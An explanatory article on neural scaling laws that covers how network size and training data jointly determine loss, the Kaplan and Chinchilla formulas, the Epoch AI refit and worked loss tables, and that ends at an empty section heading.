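# Why neural networks must grow along with their training data, and whether capacity is the bottleneck

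## What does it mean to say that model size and data must grow together?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. Since the late 2010s, researchers have measured how a trained network's error changes with its size (the number of parameters) and the number of training examples. The resulting curves are smooth enough to be called "neural scaling laws". A network of fixed size gains less and less from additional data, while a larger network trained on the same data reaches a lower error. Researchers usually summarize these findings by saying that size and data must grow together.

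Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and most of the terms come from two papers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Both groups used the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

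### Parameters, tokens and loss

Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares a model's parameters to knobs. Each setting of the knobs gives one program, and all the programs they can produce form a family. Model size, written N, is the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left a language model's embedding, the table that turns each entry of its vocabulary into a list of numbers, out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The choice matters a great deal for small models but little for large ones. A transformer with 2 layers of width 128 has 6.4 million parameters in the table and 390,000 outside it, while one with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 80 million in the table and about 1.5 billion outside it.

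Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The web pages that Kaplan and colleagues collected contained 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens. Dataset size, D, is the total length of the training text in tokens, and one pass through that text is an epoch. A second pass over the same text does not increase D. Large training runs often use different numbers of epochs for different parts of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their main model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, going through the Wikipedia articles 3.4 times but covering only 13% of the available computer code.

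At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the average over many positions is the cross-entropy. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while an average loss of 3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 5% on the right token. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of text.

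Training loss is the loss on the text used for training, and test loss is the loss on text held back. If the training loss falls well below the test loss, the network is overfitting, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues guarded against this by ending each run once the test loss stopped falling. Their smallest dataset had about 20 million tokens, which 40 steps used up, and overfitting began very early. Overfitting does not arise in a run that never reuses training text, so Hoffmann and colleagues could use the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss. Overfitting is a symptom of too little data. When a network's size is the limit, its training and test losses level off together, both too high.

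No network can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader. That reader's loss is the entropy of the text, or the irreducible loss, and any additional loss a real network has is reducible. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the two parts can't be separated from a loss figure alone. Researchers have to fit a curve to the losses of many runs and extrapolate to where it flattens. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues used this method to estimate an irreducible loss of about 3.1 nats per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels, but they could get no meaningful figure for language, even from the largest models of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted 1.69 nats per token for their text. Such an estimate is only as reliable as the formula used for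 the curve, and equating it with the entropy of the text assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would predict as well as the ideal reader.

### What training costs

Computation ties size and data together, because both draw on the same budget. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the usual rule from the fact that a transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplications. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the layers to find out how the loss depends on each parameter. Here every matrix requires two further products of the same cost, one for the derivative with respect to its parameters and one for the derivative with respect to its inputs, which the preceding layer needs. That adds 4N. The total is 6N operations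 per token, and for a whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

In this formula, unlike elsewhere, D must count every token processed, including those in second and later passes over the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the formula on six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and a detailed count of the computation came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage processed at once. In a network with a width of about 8,000, this work equals all the rest only when the passage reaches about 64,000 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N must count only the parameters in use.

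The same amount of compute can thus train very different networks. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes 5.0 × 10²³ operations by the rule. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens, which takes 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

### Power laws

The scaling laws are power laws, so multiplying a resource by a given factor always multiplies the reducible loss by the same fraction. Suppose the irreducible loss is 2.0 nats and every tenfold increase in data halves the loss above that level, as long as the network is large enough. The last column is for a smaller network of fixed size.

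| Training tokens | Reducible loss, ample network | Total loss, ample network | Total loss, fixed-size network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

In symbols, the loss of the ample network is L = L∞ + B/D^β, where L∞ is the irreducible loss, B a constant and β the exponent, here 0.30 because 10^0.30 is 2. Subtracting L∞ and taking logarithms gives

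log(L − L∞) = log B − β log D,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. On axes where each factor of ten takes up the same distance, equal steps to the right therefore bring equal steps down. The line is straight only if one subtracts the right floor, a point that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses because an error there distorts the exponent. Someone who took the irreducible loss in the table to be 1.8 would find reducible losses of 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and an exponent of about 0.22.

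Real exponents for language are smaller. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their losses without a floor and found that doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the result's influence to the range over which the power laws hold, since a line fitted to cheap small models can predict the loss of an expensive large one. That range spans six orders of magnitude in model size but little more than two in data. The general pattern does not depend on the exact functional form, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says may be an artifact of overly constrained fits.

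### What "must" means

The fixed-size network in the table has a size floor of 2.4 nats, the loss it would approach with unlimited data. More data keeps lowering its loss, and each tenfold increase lowers it by as many nats as for the ample network, because the example adds a constant 0.4 nats for the missing parameters. But its distance from the irreducible loss shrinks by 40%, then 33%, then 25%, instead of halving each time, and can never fall below 0.4 nats. To keep halving that distance, one also has to halve the 0.4, which takes a larger network. So "must grow together" means that both size and data must grow if the loss is to keep improving at the same rate. A network in this position is size-limited, while one whose loss is high mainly because it has had too little text is data-limited.

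Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a stricter law in which the scarcer of the two resources determines the reducible loss by itself, apart from smaller terms. A network limited by its size would then gain almost nothing from more text, so model size and data would almost literally have to grow together. The derivation rests on assumptions about how statistical dependencies are distributed across the training tasks. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues instead fitted smooth formulas to actual training runs. In those formulas, the scarcer resource dominates, but the other still affects the loss. This milder sense of "must" has more support from measurements.

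### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that size and data must grow together may be asserting any of these:

1. An observation: at fixed model size, the returns from more data diminish.
2. A recommendation: a fixed budget of computation should go to model size and data in a certain proportion.
3. An interpretation: a network of fixed size falls behind because it lacks room to store what further data could teach it.

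The observation that model size and data must grow together rests only on measured losses. Kaplan and colleagues reported that performance improves predictably as long as the number of parameters (N) and the size of the dataset (D) increase together, but that returns diminish if one is held fixed while the other increases.

The recommendation also depends on how much computation training takes, which is given by 6ND. It can change even when the observation does not. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both found that model size and data matter, but the first group advised spending most of any increase in computation on larger models, while the second advised raising size and data in equal proportion. A company that expects to run its model billions of times also has a reason to overtrain, which means giving a smaller network far more text than the training budget alone would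 justify, because the smaller network takes less computation to run.

Loss curves are weak evidence about why model size and data must grow together. A fitted power law summarizes how loss behaves in one regime but does not by itself identify a cause, as Zhao notes. Researchers have proposed several causes. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites work that traces the power laws to a similar regularity in the data, and other work that finds them in data with no such explicit regularity.

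The storage explanation is still appealing because a network can be far too small to hold its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Even at 32 bits per parameter, that model has less than a fiftieth of a bit of memory per token, so it must leave out nearly all of the text. This doesn't show that it loses anything useful for predicting *new* text, since much of any text is either unpredictable detail or a pattern the network has already seen many times. The storage idea is also older than the scaling laws. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) attributed the language-modelling performance of recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, to a limit on capacity per parameter.

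### Two kinds of capacity, and precision

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that a model of fixed size will be "capacity-limited". The word has two meanings, and the storage interpretation depends on only one.

Representational capacity is the range of functions that a network can express. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto illustrate it with polynomials. If the data lie on a parabola, a million points will determine a straight line's two parameters, its slope and intercept, very precisely, but the line still won't fit. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the size term in their formula in a similar way. They argued that transformers with N parameters can express only some of the possible functions from text to predictions, and that the best of these falls short of the ideal predictor. They did not mention stored bits in this argument. In practice, training may not find even that best function,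 so what slides from IIT Kharagpur call the *effective* capacity can be lower still.

Storage capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that a network can hold. Morris and colleagues measured it with random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern, so a network can lower its loss only by memorizing them. A telephone directory is similar, because no curve, however flexible, can predict the next number from the previous ones. Adding parameters increases both kinds of capacity, so a larger network's lower loss does not show which kind limited the smaller one.

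Numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter, is a separate matter. Storing a straight line's slope to more decimal places doesn't let the line curve. Higher precision also adds little storage capacity. When Morris and colleagues went from 16 to 32 bits per parameter in transformers of up to 7 million parameters, average storage capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

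## What happens when a network of fixed size is given more and more data?

To see how far a network of fixed size can improve, researchers train the same design from scratch on increasingly large subsets of a large dataset and measure its error on the same held-out examples each time. They then repeat this with larger and smaller networks. This takes many training runs. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of processor time in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*.

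### Early curves for translation, speech and images

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For translation, they trained two recurrent networks, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on increasingly large subsets of a German–English collection of 4.5 million sentence pairs. Older theory predicted that the error of such a network would fall as a power law and then level off once the network reached its capacity. A power law plus a constant fit both networks' error curves, with a typical deviation of less than 0.6%. The constant is the size floor, measured here as the share of tokens predicted wrongly rather than as a loss in nats.

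The levelling-off is easier to see in speech recognition, where the full dataset held 11,940 hours of recordings. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. So a network with 3.5 times the parameters could use about five times the data. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the best achievable trend for longer as the data grew.

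The group also searched for the best network size at each amount of data. They roughly doubled the dataset at each step, trained networks of several sizes on each subset and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. The best size always grew more slowly than the data. With ten times as much data, the best network had about 3.7 times as many parameters in image classification, 5 to 6 times as many in language models that predict words, and 6 to 8 times as many in those that predict single characters. These figures depend partly on the training method, because the group had removed safeguards against overfitting, such as the usual penalty on large parameter values. Without them, a big network can do badly on a small dataset simply because it is big.

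In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, published the same year, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained image networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers on an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had generated the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. The group then adapted each network to object detection, which means locating objects in photographs, and compared it with the same network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million images. The larger collection raised the detection score by 1.87 points for the 50-layer network and 3 points for the 152-layer one.

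The two collections differ in content and labelling as well as size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. The variety of labels seems to matter little, since with 30 million images the score was 31.2 with about 1,000 categories and 31.9 with 18,000. To test quantity more directly, Sun and colleagues trained the 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. The score rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor, with no plateau up to 300 million. But they tested only one depth on these subsets, so the finding that deeper networks gain more relies on the comparison with ImageNet.

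### Varying size and data independently

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) varied both the amount of data and the size of the network on nine datasets, six of images and three of text. The image datasets ranged from 5,640 pictures of textures to the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, and the text datasets from 0.9 million to 100 million words. For each dataset, they chose a standard network, halved the data five or six times, and changed the number of parameters by factors of four, mostly by making the layers wider or narrower. They trained a network for every combination of data size and parameter count, 42 to 49 per dataset. On ImageNet, the combinations covered about 19,000 to 1.2 million images and about 6,000 to 25.5 million parameters.

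On all nine datasets, the error of a fixed-size network fell as the amount of data grew, then leveled off at a value that depended on the network's size. The same happened when the amount of data was fixed and the network grew, except that the value then depended on the amount of data. In both cases, the error followed a power law until it leveled off. If the network kept growing on the same data, the error eventually rose again, at a point that differed between datasets.

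The grid shows whether size or data limits a network, because each network can be compared with a larger one and with one trained on more data. If only the larger one does better, size is the limit. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they added layers instead of widening them, and across three kinds of image network and two training algorithms. However, their networks were small even for 2019, and the largest text dataset had only 100 million words.

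### Transformers on text and images

Kaplan and colleagues extended the range by several orders of magnitude. Their transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They made three sweeps:

- To measure the effect of size, they trained networks of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. The standard run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or nearly six passes through the text.
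- To measure the effect of data, they trained a single design with 36 layers and about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, and stopped each run at its lowest test loss.
- To measure both together, they varied size and data at once. They stopped these runs in the same way, and used 10% dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's internal signals at each step to discourage overfitting.

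On the full dataset of 22 billion tokens, all but the largest networks showed no sign of overfitting, so Kaplan and colleagues treated it as practically unlimited data for them. According to the formula they fitted to the third sweep, going from 2.2 to 22 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.22 nats for a network with 700 million parameters, but by only about 0.005 nats for one with 1 million. The smaller improvement is well below the 0.02 nats by which the loss varies between runs that differ only in their random starting points.

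Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on images and published results for every run in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. They trained transformers, which treated small patches of each image as tokens, on up to 3 billion images. To test a network, they froze its parameters and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using ten labelled examples of each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that each of four networks with the same patch size reached across all the training lengths tried, up to 4 million steps.

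| Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 51.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| 22 million | 66.5 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| 86 million | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| 303 million | 72.2 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

With 100 times as many images, the smallest network improved by half a point and the largest by more than nine. The network with 86 million parameters had nearly stopped improving by 300 million images, while the one with 303 million was still improving slightly at 3 billion. The columns of the table show that adding parameters also helped more when there were more images. Going from 86 million to 303 million parameters added less than a point with 30 million images but almost five with 3 billion.

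### Recent sweeps and two meanings of "more data"

Later grids of language models are larger and better tuned. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports 117 models trained on computer code, in which the loss fell smoothly with more data at every fixed size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) analyses two grids of models trained mainly on text. The first, Farseer, which another group published in 2025, has 404 runs covering 25 sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and datasets from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, trained the second, which covers sizes from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and datasets from 316 million to 316 billion tokens. For every run, they set the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each step, and the batch size, the number of tokens processed per step, to suit the model size and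 the amount of data, because both settings strongly affect training.

Before fitting any overall formula, the group estimated from the Farseer losses how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data. Increasing both parameters and data lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains added together. A small network therefore gains less from the same additional text than a large one does, and the gap widens as the data grow. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues assumes that the two effects are independent, so that a given increase in data lowers the loss of both networks by the same number of nats. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), using a separate set of language models, also found that the effects of size and data were not fully separable. The interaction was much weaker in models trained on code and in Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs.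 Videau and colleagues attribute part of that difference to how each group tuned its training.

The loss was still falling at the end of every run that Videau and colleagues analysed, even though their own smallest network, with 134 million parameters, received up to 316 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per parameter. That seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which predicts that a network with 1 million parameters will almost have reached its lowest possible loss after a similar number of tokens per parameter.

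The likely explanation is that the two groups increased different things. Kaplan and colleagues changed the number of *distinct* tokens. A network that did not overfit trained equally long on each subset, so it went through a small one many times and a large one only a few times. In the grids that Videau and colleagues analysed, a larger token budget also means a longer run. The results of Zhai and colleagues separate the effect of more distinct data from the effect of longer training. Their smallest network did equally well with 30 million and 3 billion images when the number of steps was the same, because it was not memorizing the images. When it trained on the 3 billion images for longer, however, its accuracy rose from 50.1% after 1.2 million steps to 50.8% after 2 million and 52.1% after 4 million.

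The flat top row of the table shows only that more *variety* no longer helped. The floor set by the network's size lies somewhat beyond 52%. For language models of a useful size, researchers estimate the floor by extrapolating from curves that are still falling, and the estimate depends on the formula they use.

### Plateaus that are not size floors

A curve can also be flat because the remaining loss is irreducible, the learning rate does not suit the length of the run, or training ended too early.

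If a larger network reaches a lower loss after training on the same data, the smaller network's remaining loss was partly reducible. By this test, the loss at each plateau in the studies of Hestness, Rosenfeld, Kaplan and Zhai was partly reducible. *Neurograf v1* (2026) gives an especially well-controlled comparison of five Romanian language models, ranging from 160 million to about 6 billion parameters, that were trained on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. The largest reached a loss of 0.5876 bits per byte of text, and the trend across the five sizes suggests that a model with about 15 billion parameters would reach 0.55 on the same data.

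The test is conclusive only if the larger network does better. If it does not, the loss may be irreducible, or both networks may be short of data. Results that stay flat as data increases are just as ambiguous when only one network size is tested. Sun and colleagues suspected that an earlier group's detection scores had leveled off at 100 million images mainly because its networks were too small, though they also pointed to noisier labels. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in biology. Several groups had trained models of single cells, found little or no benefit from more data, and concluded that scale was not what mattered most. None of them had varied network size and data independently. The paper varied both, using networks with 1.3 million to 83.9 million parameters, and found that the loss fell with increases in either.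 It attributes the earlier flat curves to a lack of capacity.

When a larger network does better, bad tuning or short training may still explain the smaller one's worse result, because larger networks also learn more from each example. Zhai and colleagues found that a network with 5.5 million parameters had to see nearly 100 times as many images as one with 303 million to reach the same accuracy. If both train for the same number of steps, the larger one may be ahead partly because it is closer to the best accuracy it can reach.

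The learning rate usually rises briefly at the start of a run and then falls towards zero, so the parameters move quickly at first and settle later. If the rate falls too soon, the steps become too small for the network to learn much from the later data, and the loss curve flattens. If the run ends while the rate is still high, the parameters have not settled and the loss is higher than necessary. To avoid both errors, researchers have to match the schedule to the length of each run.

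Zhai and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the training length most directly. They lowered the learning rate to zero over a final stretch of steps before measuring the network at each training length they reported, so a mismatched schedule is an unlikely cause of their flat rows. Videau and colleagues set the schedule, learning rate and batch size for each run, and they warn that a badly tuned grid can hide part of the interaction between network size and the amount of data.

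Kaplan and colleagues compared many learning-rate schedules and found that the choice hardly mattered, provided the rate was high enough for long enough and then fell to nearly zero. But they published this comparison for a network with only 3 million parameters. Their standard schedule was also the same length for all datasets, so when they stopped a run early on a small dataset, its learning rate was presumably still high. This would make small datasets look worse than they are and exaggerate the benefit of more data, whereas a false plateau would understate it.

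Rosenfeld and colleagues kept all such settings fixed and acknowledged this as a limitation. In their image experiments, the learning rate fell at the same fractions of every run, such as after 30 and 60 of the 90 passes through ImageNet. But a rate that suits a network with 25 million parameters may not suit one with 6,000. They did not test whether better settings would have lowered any of their plateaus.

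Hestness and colleagues saw such errors. Their word models began to do worse than the power law predicted at 10% of the available text, and their character models at 2%. They took this as a sign of poor tuning and tried other settings. For large networks, bigger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. They did not say whether they were equally careful in tuning the small translation and speech networks that levelled off.

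The only way to find out whether training ended too early is to continue it. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) gives a clear example with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a language model's internal signals into a "dictionary" of simpler features. Larger dictionaries generally levelled off at a higher score. The largest, with 128,000 entries, accounted for 71.1% of the variation in the signals after 640 million tokens. After twice as many tokens it accounted for 72.0%, so at 640 million it had not yet reached the limit for its size.

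Sun and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their full schedule called for about ten passes through the 300 million images, but they stopped after four, which took two months on 50 processors. The detection score was still rising, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after 4. They also reused settings developed for a million images, and concluded that their results underestimate the value of data. Unfinished training and poor tuning may both have affected the results, so the advantage of the deeper networks could be larger or smaller than it seems.

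Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem in their data sweeps by training until the test loss stopped falling. They excluded their largest networks when fitting the trend with size because those networks had not fully converged. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained for a set number of passes, 90 on ImageNet and 200 on the other image datasets, and did not report results from longer runs.

Training for too long can also make large networks look worse than they are, which leads a comparison to underestimate the value of size. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained networks of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text, repeated many times. The five largest, with 127 million to 2 billion parameters, reached their lowest loss after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 passes, in order of increasing size. The loss of the three smallest showed no clear rise even after 64 passes. After 32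 passes, the networks with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters had a higher loss than after a single pass.

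## How are size and data joined in one formula, and how well does it predict new runs?

To predict the loss for an untried combination of network size and data, researchers need one formula that contains both N and D, because curves measured at a few network sizes don't give that loss. Three groups proposed such formulas between 2019 and 2022, and later groups have checked them against training runs that were not used to fit their constants.

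### From two plateaus to a sum

Rosenfeld and colleagues built their formula from the plateaus in their own grids. If ε is the error, the upper expression describes a growing network on fixed data, and the lower one a fixed network on growing data:

ε ≈ A/N^α + (a plateau that depends on D)

ε ≈ B/D^β + (a plateau that depends on N).

Both expressions have to hold for the same network. Suppose the network is enormous. In the upper expression A/N^α vanishes, which leaves only the plateau that depends on D. The lower expression must give the same number, and there the error is a power law in D plus something that does not depend on D. So the plateau that depends on D must itself be a power law in D plus a constant. The same argument for an enormous dataset makes the other plateau a power law in N plus a constant. The simplest formula with both properties is a sum:

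ε = A/N^α + B/D^β + c,

where c is the error that remains when size and data are both unlimited.

This argument would still hold if the coefficient A and exponent α varied with D, and B and β with N. Rosenfeld and colleagues held all four constant to keep the formula simple, and did not claim to have found the true law. The plateaus determine only the edges of the error surface, where one resource is far scarcer than the other, so a formula other than a sum could describe the region in between.

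A bare sum also fails for tiny networks and datasets, because it grows without limit as N or D shrinks, while a network that has learned nothing still does as well as random guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put the sum inside a second formula. If x is the sum and ε₀ the error of random guessing, the predicted error is

ε₀ · x / √(x² + η²),

with one more constant, η. When x is much larger than η, this is close to ε₀, and when x is much smaller, it is proportional to x. They picked this particular transition for convenience. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out a random tenth of the networks for each dataset and predicted their errors from the rest. With no more than six adjustable constants, the average deviation was below 1% on every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%.

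### Two formulas for language models

Kaplan and colleagues joined size and data differently, inside a bracket:

L = [(N₀/N)^(p/q) + D₀/D]^q.

Their fit gave p = 0.076, q = 0.103, N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters (without embeddings) and D₀ = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. They chose this shape on three principles:

1. Cutting the text into different tokens should multiply the loss by some overall factor, so the formula has to be able to absorb such a factor. It can, because multiplying the loss by r has the same effect as multiplying N₀ by r^(1/p) and D₀ by r^(1/q). N₀ and D₀ therefore have no fundamental meaning.
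2. With unlimited size the loss should depend on D alone, and with unlimited data on N alone.
3. As D grows, the loss should approach its limit in whole powers of 1/D. Overfitting comes from the random variation of a finite sample, and the variance of a sample shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

Kaplan and colleagues called the third principle speculative. It holds only if sample size matters more than other sources of variation, such as small training batches. It is also why the formula treats N and D differently, with an exponent on N₀/N inside the bracket but none on D₀/D. A symmetrical version would have needed another constant. The formula fitted their runs very well, except those on the smallest dataset.

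Hoffmann and colleagues returned to a sum:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, and A/N^α is how far above E the loss of even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters remains. B/D^β is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. In a run that never repeats text, more tokens mean both more steps and a larger sample, so a single term can cover both. To find the five constants, the group minimized the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using the Huber loss, an error measure that gives outlying runs less weight.

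The limits of the two formulas are as follows.

| | Bracketed formula (2020) | Additive formula (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited size | (D₀/D)^q | E + B/D^β |
| Unlimited data (the size floor) | (N₀/N)^p | E + A/N^α |
| Both unlimited | 0 | E |

Loss cannot reach zero on real text, so Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trends would have to flatten out first. Because they saw no sign of flattening in their own runs, they had no basis for estimating a constant.

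The formulas also differ in how quickly a network approaches its size floor. Expanding the bracketed formula for large D shows that the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/D, so ten times as much data removes about nine tenths of it. In the additive formula the distance is B/D^β, and with β at about 0.37, ten times as much data removes only 57%. A network can therefore be near its floor under the bracketed formula but still have much to gain under the additive one. Some of this difference comes from the experiments, since Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of distinct tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues varied the length of a single pass.

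### A worked example

Better constants exist for the additive formula than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues published. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit and found that the published constants did not match the published runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown those runs only as coloured points in a plot, so Besiroglu and colleagues worked out each network's size and training compute from its point's position in the graphics file, and its loss from the colour, to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out of the main fit five that had unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

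Two mistakes explained the mismatch. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best constants, because they averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up. The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The refit raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 nats and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. The standard errors are 0.03 for the irreducible loss and 0.02 for each exponent, but B is uncertain by more than half its value. The refit also removed a conflict with Hoffmann and colleagues' other estimates of the best ratio of data to size, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) has since confirmed.

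The table applies the refitted formula to a network with 1 billion parameters and to one with 10 billion.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 0.357 | 0.066 | 2.240 |
| 1 billion | 20 trillion | 0.357 | 0.028 | 2.203 |
| 1 billion | unlimited | 0.357 | 0 | 2.174 |
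| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the smaller network's data term by 0.43, so its loss falls by 0.20 nats, then by 0.09, then by 0.04. Text beyond 20 trillion tokens can lower the loss by at most another 0.03. The larger network would reach the smaller one's size floor with about 100 billion tokens, and with 200 billion its loss is 0.04 nats below that floor. By the 6ND rule, training the larger network on 200 billion tokens takes as much computation as training the smaller one on 2 trillion, and a tenth as much as training the smaller one on 20 trillion.

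The irreducible loss doesn't affect this comparison, because it is the same for both networks, but the other constants do. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original, unrounded values, the larger network would have a loss of 2.106 nats at 200 billion tokens. That is slightly better than the smaller one at 20 trillion (2.120) but worse than the smaller one's size floor (2.053), which the larger network would need about 460 billion tokens to reach. In any version of the additive formula, a larger network eventually gets below a smaller one's floor, and the constants determine how much text this takes. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also gives the larger network a lower loss, by a wider margin, with 1.97 nats at 200 billion tokens against a size floor of 2.32 for the smaller. Those losses are for different text and tokens, so they can't be compared with the ones in the table.

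Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so the rows for 2 trillion and 20 trillion are extrapolations. The row for unlimited text is the formula's limit as the amount of data grows.

### Why a close fit does not prove a size floor

The additive formula gives every network of finite size a floor as long as A is positive, so fitting it estimates how high the floor is but does not test whether the floor exists. The curves for language models of a useful size are still falling, and over a limited range a curve that will level off can look much like one that will keep falling very slowly.

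The same problem affects the irreducible loss, as Videau and colleagues found when they added one constant to the additive formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula when k = 1, and Kaplan and colleagues' when E = 0, β = 1 and k = q. Any value of k other than 1 makes the benefit of data depend on model size. On the two grids of models trained mainly on text, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the estimate of E, the irreducible loss, fell with it. The estimate fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's own grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer grid, which uses a different measure of loss. Because the loss was still falling in every run, the measurements determine the total loss but not how much of it is constant and how much is still slowly shrinking, so Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the irreducible loss is close to zero.

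The size floor of a particular network seems less sensitive to the choice of formula. With the rounded constants for Meta's grid, a network with 1 billion parameters has a floor of about 2.2 in the additive formula and slightly more in the coupled one. The coupled formula's irreducible loss, E, is 0.6 lower, but its size term is larger by about the same amount.

The constants may be uncertain even when the formula is settled. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the additive formula to four published sets of runs, including Hoffmann and colleagues', using the usual method of searching from many initial guesses and keeping the best result. They then looked for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions for training runs with 300 times as much compute as the largest in the data. Across these fits, the highest and lowest estimates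 of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and 146 for another, with the other two in between.

Incomplete searches account for part of that spread, since the usual method left the fitting error between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error differed by a factor of 75. The underlying differences in loss are less alarming, because at large scale the loss falls so slowly that a small difference in predicted loss becomes a large difference in compute.

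### Predicting larger runs with the additive formula

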